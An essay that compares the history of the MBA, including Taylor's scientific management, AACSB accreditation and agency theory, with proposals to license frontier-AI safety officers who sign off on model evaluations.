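# The MBA as a precedent for certifying the people who sign off on frontier AI

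## What is being compared, and what would make it a precedent?

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that safety officers at AI developers could need a personal licence to sign off on certain evaluations of their employers' models. The licence would come from a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision.

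American universities tried something related when they set out to turn management into a profession like law or medicine. That effort produced the Master of Business Administration (MBA), which Harvard first offered in 1908. The degree spread around the world, but management never came to require a licence.

### The officer and the signature

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the models are general-purpose, the same one can write software, answer a medical question or help plan an experiment, and its maker cannot list every use in advance. For legal purposes, Thomas would for now set the threshold at 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations in training. He says that only a handful of models on the market meet it, and concedes that it measures the scale of training, not what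 a model can do.

Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which are tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives a hypothetical case in which a new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run more tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, it must reduce the danger or hold the model back.

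Somebody has to sign off on a model, which means putting their name to a recorded statement that it may go into use or that an assessment of it is sound. The safety officer is the developer's employee who is responsible for the evaluations and signs off. Thomas expects a licence to make safety officers personally accountable and to give them a credential they can take to another employer.

The body that would issue the certification does not exist. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) then circulated inside the administration and stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

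*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) would license far more of the industry, requiring a licence for every engineer who builds commercial AI products. Britain's chartered institute for IT has called on the industry to "professionalise" so that the public can have confidence in its products (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). Sharma and Thomas both use well-established professions as models. Sharma names medicine, accounting, law and engineering, and Thomas names actuaries and attorneys. None of these proposals works through the comparison with management. That is a pity, because successful professions don't show what happens when an occupation sets out to become a profession and stops halfway.

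### Degree, certification, licence, accreditation

People use these four words loosely, but much of the argument depends on distinguishing them. The first three rows below follow Workcred's *How Do Credentials Differ?* (2018), a chart of American credentials. The last follows CHEA's *What Is Accreditation?* (1998), a guide by the council that vets American accreditors.

| | Who receives it | Who grants it | How long it lasts | Everyday example |
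|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | A person who has completed a course of study | A university or college | For life | A bachelor's degree in engineering |
| Certification | A person who has passed an independent test of competence | A non-governmental body | For a set period; the issuer can withdraw it | A certified energy auditor |
| Licence | A person who meets the legal requirements of an occupation | A government agency | Usually for a set period; the issuer can withdraw it | A registered nurse |
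| Accreditation | A school or a programme | A private association | Until the next review, usually after 5 to 10 years | A dental school's approved status |

Becoming a dentist in the United States involves three of the four. The dental school must be accredited, and the student must earn a degree there before taking the state's licensing examination.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certifications and licenses* distinguishes certifications, which non-governmental bodies issue, from licences, which government agencies issue and which carry legal authority to work. Thomas's licence fits this scheme badly because an SRO is a private body. It would still work as a licence, because SRO rules have the force of law and an officer could not sign without it. American finance already works this way, since a broker must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private SRO,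 to trade securities. So "licence" here means a legal permission that a person must have to do certain work, whoever issues it.

The MBA is a degree rather than a certification, because the university that teaches the students also grades them, and nobody takes the degree away from a manager who turns out to be incompetent. The school is often accredited by AACSB, the main American accreditor of business schools. AACSB's *Accreditation Process* describes a mixture of self-assessment and peer review of the school, and no AACSB examiner tests the graduates.

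The MBA was never a licence. Khurana, Nohria and Penrice point out in *Management as a Profession* that management has no required degree, entrance examination or licensing system. They add that the MBA had become a requirement in practice for many people who wanted senior executive posts or jobs in investment banking and consulting. That requirement came from employers' habits rather than from the law.

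### Skill added and skill revealed

Economists have two explanations of why a credential might be worth having. The first is human capital, the skill and knowledge that training adds to a person. Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate who pioneered the idea, writes in the online library Econlib that it is capital because it yields income over many years, and human because nobody can separate people from what they know.

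Signalling means using a credential to reveal ability that its holder already had. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that a credential can distinguish able people from others only if able people need less money, time or effort to earn it.

In Spence's example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are each worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to anyone with less. The less productive workers don't enrol if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** has to be above 1. The more productive workers enrol if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** has to be below 2. For any *y\** between 1 and 2, the employer judges every worker's productivity correctly,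 even though the education has not changed anyone's output.

The height of the bar is arbitrary within that range. Raising *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the cost to each able worker from 0.55 to 0.95 but gives the employer no more information. The length and expense of a course therefore don't prove that it teaches much.

A regulator, or a hospital about to use the model, may not care where the signer's skill came from, as long as the signer has it. The source matters once the credential becomes compulsory. If the course adds skill, sending every safety officer through it should improve the sign-offs. If it only reveals ability, the officers who pass will work as they did before, and any gain has to come from turning away those who fail.

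A credential may also sort people well for one job and badly for a different one because, as Spence mentions in a footnote, how hard a signal is to acquire can depend on one kind of ability and not another. A place at a selective business school may well reveal intelligence and persistence, but it is much less obvious that it reveals a readiness to tell a chief executive that a model's release has to wait.

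### Five points of comparison

An old case is a useful guide to a new one if the two share the features that affect the outcome. For a credential, five features seem to matter most: the problem it is meant to solve, the kind of knowledge behind it, the holder's relationship to the employer, its legal force, and how visible failures are.

People disagree about what the problem is in AI. Sharma blames engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Thomas sees competition as the root cause, because a company that spends more time on safety releases its models later and loses customers. Training can correct ignorance, but it does nothing about an employer's orders or a race between companies unless the credential also gives its holder some power to refuse. The founders of business schools also had mixed aims. Khurana and colleagues describe a search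 for principles to replace rule of thumb, but they also quote Wallace Donham, the second dean of Harvard Business School, who wanted to multiply "socially minded business men". He wanted better conduct as well as better technique, which makes the two cases more alike than their subjects suggest.

Knowledge here means material on which examiners could agree on the right answers. Medical schools teach a body of science that every student has to master. The first teachers of management had no such body of knowledge, and Khurana and colleagues doubt that their successors found one. The legal scholar Bryan Choi raises a similar objection about AI. He doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that this is why the field should professionalise, since a profession would force it to mature. That would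 work only if an occupation can organise first and find its knowledge afterwards, which can be tested against the long history of management.

The MBA may be a better guide to a safety officer's relation to the employer than medicine or law in their traditional form, where the practitioner served patients or clients directly. Managers and safety officers are both salaried employees. Khurana and colleagues note that conflict necessarily arises when professionals, who claim autonomy, work inside organisations that run on authority. Lawyers' professional culture partly addresses this conflict. According to an article in the Law Gazette, even the most junior lawyer learns to question superiors when something seems wrong, and the article calls for a similar mechanism among AI developers. But a safety officer is paid partly for being willing to obstruct the firm's business, which a manager is ordinarily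 expected to advance.

The MBA and a licence to sign off on frontier AI differ most in legal force. A company that appoints a chief executive without an MBA breaks no rule, but under a licensing scheme, a release with an unlicensed signature would be a violation. Findings about a voluntary degree may therefore not apply to a compulsory licence. They could mislead in either direction, because a licence can legally exclude people, which the MBA could not, and can also give its holder a reason to refuse to sign that an employer has to respect.

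Failure may also be harder to see in frontier AI sign-off than in management. In Spence's model, the employer learns what a worker is worth some time after hiring, and corrects any mistaken belief about what a credential means. Management offers this kind of feedback, though luck and the state of the economy blur it. Sign-off on frontier AI may offer very little. A careless approval can pass without consequence for years and look just like a careful one. If it does end in disaster, the lesson comes too late, since Thomas argues for checks before release because the worst harms would be irreversible. A credential for safety officers could therefore stay in high regard for a long time without being any good.

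### Three uses of a precedent

A precedent can show that something is possible, warn of a way to fail, or support a prediction about effects. Thomas's April article uses American finance for all three. Self-regulatory organizations have operated under the Securities and Exchange Commission since 1934, so the form is workable. He also draws lessons from their scandals, such as FINRA's creation of a whistleblower office after Bernard Madoff's fraud. He predicts that compulsory membership would end the race among AI developers to cut corners on safety. He bases this prediction on a similarity between the two industries, but he doesn't measure how brokers behaved before and after they had to join, and he acknowledges that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen.

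The MBA is a single well-documented case, which is enough to show that universities can create a credential employers want before anyone has agreed on the theory behind it. It is not evidence that a general licence for managers would work, because there has never been one.

A warning also needs an account of what caused the failure and some reason to think the same cause is present in the new case. Khurana and colleagues argue that management took on many of the appearances and privileges of a profession while evading the constraints. Their example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which had a code of ethics while its top managers were destroying shareholders' wealth. The absence of a licence for managers can't be the whole explanation, because Khurana and colleagues concede in a note that lawyers and accountants helped Enron too, and those occupations had licences and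 enforceable codes.

Using the MBA to predict that licensed officers would let fewer dangerous models through requires the most evidence. That prediction would need a close match on the five points above, and outcomes for otherwise similar people with and without the credential. Similar groups are hard to find. Becker notes that people with more schooling also tend to have higher IQs and richer, better-educated parents, so simply comparing graduates with everyone else would mix the effects of the degree with those of earlier advantages. For the MBA, the nearest available measurements are graduates' pay and the performance of the firms they run, neither of which measures how well anyone judges whether a dangerous product is ready for release.

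## Why did American universities begin to train managers, and what did scientific management contribute?

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, Americans who wanted to form a corporation needed a special act of their state legislature. The states then opened incorporation to practically anyone. *The Retreat of Professionalism in Business Education* (Khurana, 2009) describes a rise from a few dozen corporations nationwide to ten thousand new ones a year in states like New Jersey and Ohio. Some corporations grew enormous, and their shareholders left daily decisions to salaried managers who owned little of the business.

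From about 1880 to 1920, Americans argued over who should control the power of large private corporations. Shareholders, trade unions and government regulators each had a claim, and some people wanted to break up the largest companies. Khurana writes that managers put themselves forward too, arguing that they could run the corporation in the interest of society because they did not belong to capital, labour or the state. *The invention of the business school*, Butler's review of Khurana's longer history of the schools, adds that a string of corporate scandals had made the public distrustful. Managers needed a better claim to authority than already holding the jobs.

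Labour conflict made the question urgent. A strike at the Bethlehem steelworks in Pennsylvania in 1910 led to rioting, and the U.S. Senate's *Report on Strike at Bethlehem Steel Works, South Bethlehem, Pennsylvania* (1910) covered the men's hours, overtime and Sunday work as well as the violence. That October, a bomb killed twenty-one people at the Los Angeles Times building. Snow, in *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, traces the bombing to a fight between ironworkers and California manufacturers, and says it prompted Congress to approve a federal commission on industrial relations.

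Edward Jones, who taught at the University of Michigan, argued in 1913 that universities should train managers. In the passages Khurana quotes, Jones says the first great industrialists fought their way up through exceptional natural ability. Their sons, "reared in self-indulgence", mostly had neither the talent nor the wish to succeed them. A "special class of administrators" was taking over instead, midway between the owners of stocks and bonds on one side and wage-earners and consumers on the other. A college could teach these administrators scientific principles and make them conscious of their "trusteeship".

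Jones had good reason to say that the ability to run a company doesn't pass reliably from father to son, and that somebody had to prepare successors. His idea of managers as trustees is less convincing. A legal trustee answers to a court and can be sued by the beneficiaries, whereas Jones relied on a sense of duty learned at college. Jones, a professor, also hoped that administrators would come to see themselves as "an intellectual aristocracy", an idea that flattered his prospective students.

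### The first schools

By the time Jones wrote, universities had been teaching business for three decades. The University of Pennsylvania founded the Wharton School of Finance in 1881 for undergraduates, who took accounting and commercial law along with economics and government. Chicago and California followed in 1898. Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Administration and Finance, founded in 1900, admitted students after three years of college and taught them for two more, largely in business subjects. Harvard's business school, founded in 1908, was for college graduates. Butler counts twenty-five new university business schools in the first thirteen years of the twentieth century.

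Harvard's business school began on a modest budget. Its first dean, the economic historian Edwin Gay, recalled in a speech nineteen years later that Rockefeller money provided $12,500 a year for five years and that the economist Frank Taussig raised an equal amount from friends (Gay, 1927, *Gay Traces Rapid Rise of School to Present Position*). Charles Eliot, Harvard's president, thought five years would be enough to prove the school's worth, but Gay asked for at least fifteen.

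Eliot had no doubt that there was something to teach. *Getting Down to Business* (Carr, 2008) quotes him calling business "in its upper walks" a "highly intellectual calling" that required languages, economics, industrial organization, commercial law and wide reading about the resources and habits of other nations. These subjects suited an educated merchant, but the university already taught most of them elsewhere, and only industrial organization comes close to the work of managing people.

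Gay recalled that from the start the teachers had to ask which subjects mattered most and how to teach them, and that the question never went away. Some subjects had no trained teachers and nothing in print. The school taught the subjects that had an academic tradition, and for the rest it invited businessmen to lecture or to describe their problems to the class. Gay complained that a speaker might spend the hour on a topic far from the one he had been assigned. A school that wanted the standing of law and medicine needed more systematic material, which an engineer in Philadelphia said he had.

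### How Taylor's method worked

Frederick Winslow Taylor came from a wealthy Philadelphia family but started in the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in 1878, where he rose from labourer to foreman. He believed that the men were producing about a third of what they could. *Scientific Management* (Drury, 1915) explains that they had good reason to hold back. The company paid by the piece, and when a man worked faster and earned, say, 30% more than the others, a company officer would notice it on the payroll and cut the rate. The men would then be working harder for the same money, so they agreed to work slowly and hid from management how fast the job could be done.

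Taylor concluded that management's ignorance was the root cause of the trouble, and *The Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) sets out his remedy.

1. An observer divides a job into small movements and times each one with a stopwatch.
2. Management works out the best way of doing the job from these observations, standardises the tools and writes the method on an instruction card.
3. Management selects workers who suit the job and trains them in the method, where previously they had trained themselves.
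4. It sets each worker a task for the day, with a time limit. Anyone who finishes correctly and on time earns 30% to 100% more than ordinary wages. In Taylor's early version, the differential rate, a worker who fell short also lost money.
5. Planning moves from the worker to a separate planning room, where clerks keep the records and write out the next day's tasks.

Taylor wanted a planning room because nobody can work at a machine and a desk at the same time, and because he thought that in most cases "one type of man" was needed to plan and a quite different type to carry out the plan. This separation of planning from doing the work mattered most to the universities, since it created jobs that consisted of studying and directing other people's work. A college could plausibly claim to prepare people for those jobs, and Taylor wrote that leaders must be "trained right as well as born right".

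### Forty-seven tons of pig iron

Taylor's favourite illustration came from the Bethlehem works, where he consulted from 1898 to 1901. Labourers there picked up 92-pound bars of crude iron, called pigs, carried them up a plank and dropped them in a railway car. Each man loaded about 12½ long tons (2,240 pounds each) a day for $1.15. Taylor wrote that a first-class man ought to load 47 or 48.

He then described choosing a thrifty, energetic man whom he called Schmidt. Taylor's staff offered Schmidt $1.85 a day if he would do exactly as he was told. A supervisor with a watch told him when to lift, walk and rest. By half past five he had loaded 47½ tons, or about 1,156 pigs, which is one every 31 seconds for ten hours. Schmidt earned 60% more, while the company's labour cost fell from about 9 cents a ton to about 4.

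Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni wanted to know what had become of Schmidt. Among Taylor's papers they found the original report on the pig-iron work, written in June 1899 by his assistants James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle. *Taylor's Pig Tale*, which they published in 1974, compares that report with Taylor's account. Harada's 1977 Japanese-language article, *On Taylor's "Pig-Iron Handling Experiment"*, goes through most of their findings point by point.

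| | Taylor's account, 1911 | The assistants' report, 1899 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron to be loaded | About 80,000 tons | About 10,000 tons |
| Size of the gang | About 75 men | 19 or 20 in the main gang; other gangs also loaded iron |
| Output before | 12½ tons per man per day | 12.8 tons |
| Origin of the target | Careful study of a proper day's work | A 14-minute trial at full speed, less 40% |
| Choice of Schmidt | Several days' study of 75 men, then of the best four | He volunteered after other men had refused piece rates and lost their jobs |
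| Output after | 47½ tons, almost without fail, for three years | An average of 45.9 tons in early June 1899, with days as low as 30.7 and as high as 68.3 |

The target of 45 tons per man per day came from a short trial on 13 March 1899, when the assistants, Gillespie and Wolle, picked ten of the best men and told them to load as fast as they could. The men loaded 16 tons in 14 minutes and were exhausted. Gillespie and Wolle calculated that this came to 75 tons per man over a ten-hour day, then took off 40% for rest and delays. Snow asks why they didn't take off 55% or 60%. Harada notices that the multiplication is also wrong, because 16 tons shared among ten men in 14 minutes comes to less than 69 tons per man per day. Taking 40% off that would have given a target of about 41 tons.

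Taylor also cited a law of fatigue, by which a man could carry 92-pound pigs of iron for only 43% of the day. Wrege and Perroni found that the "rest" was the walk back empty-handed from the railroad car.

On 16 March, ten men refused to work for 3.75 cents a ton, and the company fired them the next day. Seven others volunteered at the end of the month. Five turned up on the first day and three on the second, and by that evening the piece-rate gang was more or less one man, Henry Noll, the real Schmidt, who weighed about 135 pounds. He had in effect selected himself by not giving up. ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll (1871-1925)* quotes an assistant who wrote that most of the others would "break down after two or three days".

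Harada doubts that the discrepancies change much, since in both versions the company gets nearly four times the work for about 60% more pay. He is right about the bargain, as Noll loaded more than 45 tons on many days and a man called Simon Conrad averaged 55. But Taylor told the story to prove that management had become a science, and the discrepancies are serious for that purpose. The assistants measured the 14 minutes but guessed the 40%, so the resulting figure of 45 tons was partly a guess, though it looked like a measurement. A safety officer could make the same mistake by measuring a model's abilities carefully and then allowing a margin of safety that nobody has justified.

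Taylor did real scientific research on cutting metal. He spent twenty-six years and at least $150,000 on it, by Drury's account, and he helped to develop high-speed steel, which greatly improved machine tools. Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, says that discovery secured Taylor's fame as an inventor, and calls the Schmidt story "largely apocryphal". Taylor knew far more about metal than about labourers, but audiences heard about both from him and had little means of telling which claims were sound.

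### From a rate hearing to the classroom

Few people outside engineering had heard of scientific management before the Eastern Rate Case of 1910. Railroads in the north-eastern United States wanted to charge more for freight, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that oversaw their prices, held hearings. The railroads blamed a recent wage rise of 5% to 8%. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer for the companies that shipped the freight, replied that better management would let the railroads raise wages and cut costs at the same time.

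According to Drury, the lawyer Brandeis met some of Taylor's associates in October, while preparing his witnesses, to agree on one name for their methods. The name had to describe the system and also appeal to the imagination. They considered "Taylor System", "Shop Management" and "Efficiency", and settled on "scientific management".

The testimony in November caused a sensation, especially the consultant Harrington Emerson's claim that the railroads could save $1 million a day. Drury counts 15 magazine and journal articles on efficiency in 1910 and 59 in 1911. The commission was much harder to persuade than the public. It refused the increase, mainly because the railroads had been earning so well, and gave scientific management two short paragraphs in a 64-page report. It called the system experimental everywhere and said that nobody had shown it would work on railroads to any great extent.

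Universities quickly took up scientific management. The Tuck School held a three-day conference on it in October 1911, and by 1915 Harvard, Columbia, New York University, Syracuse and Pennsylvania State all had courses or lecture series on it. Gay had introduced the subject at Harvard before the publicity. *Course for Business Men*, a notice in the student newspaper in February 1909, lists the lecturers for a course on industrial organization, which was also open to businessmen over 21 with three years' experience. Taylor was to speak twice on the principles of shop management, and his associate Carl Barth once on factory equipment. These were three of the twenty-nine lectures, and the others covered subjects such as accounting, trade-marks, office work and the organization of large companies.

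### What investigators found in the shops

Trade unions were hostile to scientific management from early on. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated the system in 1911 and 1912, and cautiously approved some of its features while condemning others. The federal Commission on Industrial Relations went further, questioning Taylor in April 1914 and having the economist Robert Hoxie investigate workplaces that used the system. Hoxie reported in 1915.

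Snow reports that the commission's investigators found there had been strikes at several workplaces using Taylor's system, although Taylor had written that there had never been a strike among men working under it. In its final report, the commission saw "no reasonable basis" for many of the claims that the system protected workers' health. The commissioners broadly agreed that the calculations and accounting might have a place in the factory, but that workers needed a say in how employers used them.

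At the hearing, William Thompson, the commission's lawyer, asked Taylor who hired and paid the investigator who timed the work, and who decided when a worker disputed the result. Taylor said that his code of laws decided it. "A code of laws is an inanimate thing and cannot decide anything," Thompson replied. Somebody always had to apply the code, and that person worked for the employer. Thompson's questions would apply equally well to a safety officer, whose measurements may be excellent but who is paid by the company that wants to release the model.

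### Why the schools dropped it and what they kept

Khurana and colleagues say that business schools soon abandoned scientific management as the core of their curriculum. Drury's definition suggests why. He excluded buying and selling, the choice of products, finance, accounts and the technology of production, which left the control of people at work. That was a reasonable subject for a factory planning room, but Gay wanted Harvard to train executives and "be satisfied with nothing less". Executives spend much of their time on the subjects Drury excluded. The schools eventually organized their teaching around a firm's main activities, such as finance and marketing.

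Khurana and colleagues argue that scientific management nevertheless helped the schools by making scientific reasoning seem applicable to business, which helped make business a respectable university subject. The schools could drop Taylor's stopwatch methods and keep the idea that management had principles to discover. Gay was still using Taylor's vocabulary in 1927, when he said that the rule of thumb was giving way to "instruments of precision". In the same speech he admitted how little people in business knew about management, which he called a "delicate and difficult matter".

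That admission bears on the hope that an occupation can organise first and develop its knowledge later. By 1927 Harvard's business school had its own faculty, a growing number of students and a new campus donated by the banker George Baker, but the occupation's body of knowledge lagged well behind.

A sceptical visitor once told Gay that nobody could teach judgement, courage and resourcefulness. Gay asked whether the military academy at West Point helped to produce good officers, and the visitor, who admired West Point, accepted the comparison. A school can be useful without producing Napoleons, and technical knowledge can steady a person's judgement. But the analogy assumes that a business school had as much to teach as a military academy, which was what the sceptics doubted.

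### Academics in the lead

Khurana stresses that the demand for a profession of management came mainly from a small group of professors, along with a few managers who hoped to raise their own status. They believed that founding business schools would create the profession. In medicine and law, leading practitioners had pressed for one to separate themselves from "hacks, quacks, and snake oil salesmen", as he put it in an interview with Inside Higher Ed.

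On balance, the evidence favours Khurana over Gay, who told his audience in 1927 that the business world had "summoned the school into being". Gay was speaking at the opening of buildings that a banker had paid for, so he had reason to be grateful. His claim has some support, since several businessmen gave the school time and advice from the beginning, and the old system of apprenticeship was breaking down. But by his own account, a university president announced the school and a professor raised half the first money, while many businessmen insisted that executives were born and not made.

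Engineers had been organising the study of management for years. In 1886 the manufacturer Henry Towne urged the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to collect papers on running a factory as well as on machinery, and Taylor presented much of his own work there. But the society's members already had a profession and were adding management to what an engineer should know, so they had no need to found a separate profession for managers, least of all one open to non-engineers.

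Because academics led the effort to make management a profession, business schools could create courses and degrees on their own authority, but they could not make managers join. Doctors who had trained for years had a direct interest in rules that kept out quacks, who were taking their patients. Managers gained little from an examination they might fail, since they got their jobs from employers, who could judge them as they pleased. In AI, Britain's chartered institute for IT, a practitioners' body, wants the industry to professionalise, but the licence that Thomas proposes would come from a regulator, whether or not safety officers had asked for one.

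## What did accreditation and the degree certify, and why was no licence required?

On 17 June 1916, seventeen deans met in Chicago to agree on what a university business school should be. According to *AACSB Journey in Business Education*, a 2026 history by Kamel and AACSB's president, they feared that business would lose its place beside law, medicine and engineering because its teaching was uneven. Edwin Gay of Harvard was one of the three deans who led the founding of AACSB. AACSB (2021) lists fourteen schools that joined at the start.

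The deans hoped to improve managers as well as schools. Butler's *The invention of the business school* quotes Khurana's judgement that they meant to turn management into "a genuine profession". But the association's members were schools, and it had no authority over managers or their employers.

### One school, one vote

A committee wrote AACSB's first minimum standards in December 1917, and the members adopted them in 1919. Business teaching needed such standards. Khurana found that fewer than half of the teachers at the leading early schools had doctorates, and in some places a course on Roman trade routes counted towards a business degree. James Bonbright of Columbia complained to the association that the schools had "drifted into the convenient practice of entertaining students with what we know".

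By the 1920s business had overtaken engineering as the most common subject for American undergraduates, although business students were among the weakest at their universities in both mathematics and verbal skills. After the Second World War the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, brought in many more students. A business school needed no laboratory and could hire a local accountant to teach. Veterans complained to Congress about the quality of the courses, and when Congress renewed the benefits for Korean War veterans, it limited them to accredited schools.

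AACSB's members voted in 1953 to become an accrediting agency. Khurana says the association never seriously tried to raise its standards, because each school had an equal vote and the weaker ones did not want to lose federal money. Kamel gives a more favourable account, in which AACSB gained the power to put schools on probation or suspend them, and began to review schools regularly. Both accounts can be true, because a strict review can still apply a low standard. AI developers in a self-regulatory organisation would be similarly tempted to set a low standard for their own safety officers if they could vote on it.

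### Counting professors and books

Two reports on American business education came out in 1959, one by Robert Gordon and James Howell for the Ford Foundation and the other by Frank Pierson for the Carnegie Corporation. Both pushed the schools towards social science and quantitative methods. Business research had a poor reputation at the time. Bazin's (2010) review of Khurana's *From Higher Aims to Hired Hands* quotes a passage on a 1950s survey, which found mostly "superficial, anecdotal examples or broad generalizations" that few people had tested.

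The Ford Foundation had already begun to pay for reform. By Butler's account, it gave Harvard's business school $5.2 million between 1953 and 1964. Khurana writes that the foundation saw badly trained managers as a danger to the country because they might drive workers towards radical politics. It decided to start with the teachers, believing that faculty had to be professionals themselves before they could make professionals of their students. The model was a new business school at Carnegie in Pittsburgh, which taught computing and wartime techniques such as linear programming, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources.

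AACSB followed with numerical rules in 1969. Full-time staff had to teach at least 75% of courses, and between 40% and 80% of the faculty needed doctorates, depending on the level of degrees the school offered. AACSB also set minimums for students' grades and for their scores on the GMAT, the standard admissions test for business schools. *AACSB Accreditation Standards* (Guth and Stonebraker, 2021) describes the detailed guidelines AACSB had until 1991 on how many books and journals a school's library should hold.

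These rules probably did improve the schools, since a full-time teacher with a doctorate is on average a safer choice than someone hired for being available. But they measured what went into a school, not what its students learned. The only common exam was the GMAT, which tests applicants' general reasoning before they have studied any management. There was no equivalent at the end of the course, so an employer could compare two graduates' ability when they applied more easily than what they had learned since.

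The new professors also had divided loyalties. Khurana says that young academics at business schools had a better chance of a permanent post if they presented themselves as economists, sociologists or psychologists rather than as management researchers. Business schools became more rigorous by borrowing from disciplines with their own research questions, but it remained doubtful whether the result was a science of management.

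### From fixed rules to each school's own mission

In 1991 AACSB stopped measuring every school against the same template and began judging whether each was achieving its own mission, so a college that concentrated on teaching could earn accreditation alongside a research university. In 2003 it added a requirement called "assurance of learning", under which schools must directly assess what the students in each degree programme have learned.

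Assurance of learning is the closest accreditation has come to examining graduates, but it evaluates the programme rather than individual students, using measures the school chooses. If a fifth of the students do badly on an exercise in financial analysis, the reviewers will want to know how the school plans to improve the course, but those students may still graduate.

AACSB's 2020 standards were more flexible still. They contain no model curriculum and no minimum admission scores, and an accredited school that falls short of the 40% guideline for research-qualified staff in a subject may argue that its results are good anyway. This flexibility is reasonable, since AACSB had accredited more than 900 schools in over 50 countries by 2021, and a reading list suited to Ohio would be of little use in Cairo. But it also means that an accredited MBA no longer implies any particular knowledge. Khurana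 said in 2009 that Stanford and Chicago had dropped all their required courses because the faculty could not agree on what students needed to know.

In 1980 AACSB adopted separate standards for one business subject, accounting, which it recognised as a learned profession with a distinctive practice. Accounting, unlike management, already had a licensing examination outside the university, so a school that taught accounting badly would eventually see its graduates fail.

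Most MBA schools were unaccredited. Khurana counts 138 schools in 1955 and more than 955 in 2009, when two-thirds had no accreditation. Bazin reports that the accredited share was also about a third in the late 1970s, when the dean at Berkeley said that some schools came "very close to selling the degree".

Khurana points out that the number of law and medical schools did not rise dramatically over the same period. An American medical school that loses its accreditation can no longer prepare its students for a licence, so few people would pay to attend it. An unaccredited business school could still sell a degree that some employers accepted. Kamel estimates that about 6% of the world's more than 17,000 business schools are accredited. AACSB's founders set out to make management a profession, but Kamel and AACSB's president describe it as "taught everywhere yet governed nowhere as a coherent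 profession".

### Management and law against four criteria

Khurana and colleagues use four criteria to decide whether an occupation is a profession, and find that management meets none of them. The lawyer Ben Heineman replied in *A Business Lawyer's Critique* that law, one of their two model professions, does not really meet the criteria either. The table compares their findings with his.

| Criterion | Management, according to Khurana and colleagues | Law, according to Heineman |
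|---|---|---|
| A common body of knowledge with an accepted theory behind it | Schools tried sociology, psychology and physiology, then settled on economics, which neglects much of social life inside a firm | The law is too vast and changeable; the best schools teach critical thinking through a few core subjects |
| Certification before practice | No required degree, examination or further training | Students cram for a superficial bar examination and forget most of it |
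| Commitment to the public good, without maximising profit | Schools teach managers to serve shareholders | For more than a generation, large firms have chased higher profits per partner |
| A code of ethics that somebody enforces | No shared code, and no body that can expel a manager | Codes cover gross misconduct, much of which is illegal anyway |

The second criterion includes keeping up to date. Khurana and colleagues note that experienced executives have no explicit obligation to learn about new financial derivatives, even when they sit on a board that must approve them. Enrolment figures suggest that managers with MBAs are the least likely to return for more training.

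The third criterion allows professionals to make a profit, but not to maximise it at the expense of their duties. In exchange for this restraint, society lets them control entry to their work and regulate themselves. The fourth criterion depends on the second, because a profession enforces its code by teaching it, testing it in the licensing examination and taking away the licence of anyone who breaks it.

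Heineman's picture of law is unflattering and fairly persuasive, coming from a lawyer who has worked in a large firm, in government and in business. Law still differs from management in one large respect, because a state can stop a lawyer from practising and nobody has a similar general power over managers. His argument also weakens a common explanation, that management has no licence because it lacks an agreed body of knowledge. If law has a licence without such a body of knowledge, the lack of one cannot be the whole reason management never got a licence.

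### From trustee to agent

When Harvard opened its new business campus in 1927, Owen Young, the chairman of General Electric, said that business was taking on the obligations of a profession, including "the responsibility for its own discipline". He saw the manager as a trustee for society, as Edward Jones had before the First World War, but fifty years later business schools were teaching nearly the opposite.

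The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business was to increase its profits. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave economists a way to analyse the conflict between owners and managers. In their agency theory, shareholders are principals who hire a manager as their agent, but he has his own interests and they cannot watch everything he does. Suppose a manager wants a company jet that costs $1 million more than it is worth to the business. If he owns the whole company, the waste costs him $1 million. If he owns 2% of the shares, it costs him $20,000 and the other shareholders pay $980,000. They can protect themselves by monitoring him or by tying his pay to the share price.

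Many business schools concluded that managers should put shareholders' interests ahead of everyone else's, a doctrine known as shareholder primacy. Jensen and Meckling built a course on their ideas at the University of Rochester in the late 1970s, and Khurana says it spread to all the major business schools within five years. Jensen was pleased that the course made students "more tough-minded" and less attached to the view that a company should also serve employees, customers and the public. In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, adopted shareholder primacy too.

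Jensen objected to trusteeship because a manager who owes something to everybody can defend almost any decision, since whatever hurts one group will probably help another. Without a single measure of success, nobody can hold the manager to account, and "socially responsible" may come to mean whatever the manager prefers. Jones and Young, who relied on managers' sense of duty, had no good answer to this.

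Khurana and colleagues argue that this remedy, pay in shares and options, led directly to many of the worst abuses in the scandals around Enron, since a manager whose wealth depends on the share price has a reason to inflate it. Jensen himself later called stock options "managerial heroin", although he still rejected any duty to groups other than shareholders. Options would also be a strange way to pay a safety officer, because an officer who held them would usually gain more from signing off than from refusing.

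Khurana relies heavily on agency theory, perhaps too heavily. *From Higher Aims to Hired Hands* (Gillies, 2009), another review of the book, finds its argument less convincing from about 1970 onwards. Pension funds and other large investors were demanding more control over companies at the same time, for their own reasons. Harvard had also been awarding MBAs for more than sixty years when Jensen and Meckling published their theory, and managers had never needed a licence in that time. Agency theory helps to explain why business schools gave up the ambition to create a profession, but not why they had failed to create one while they still wanted to.

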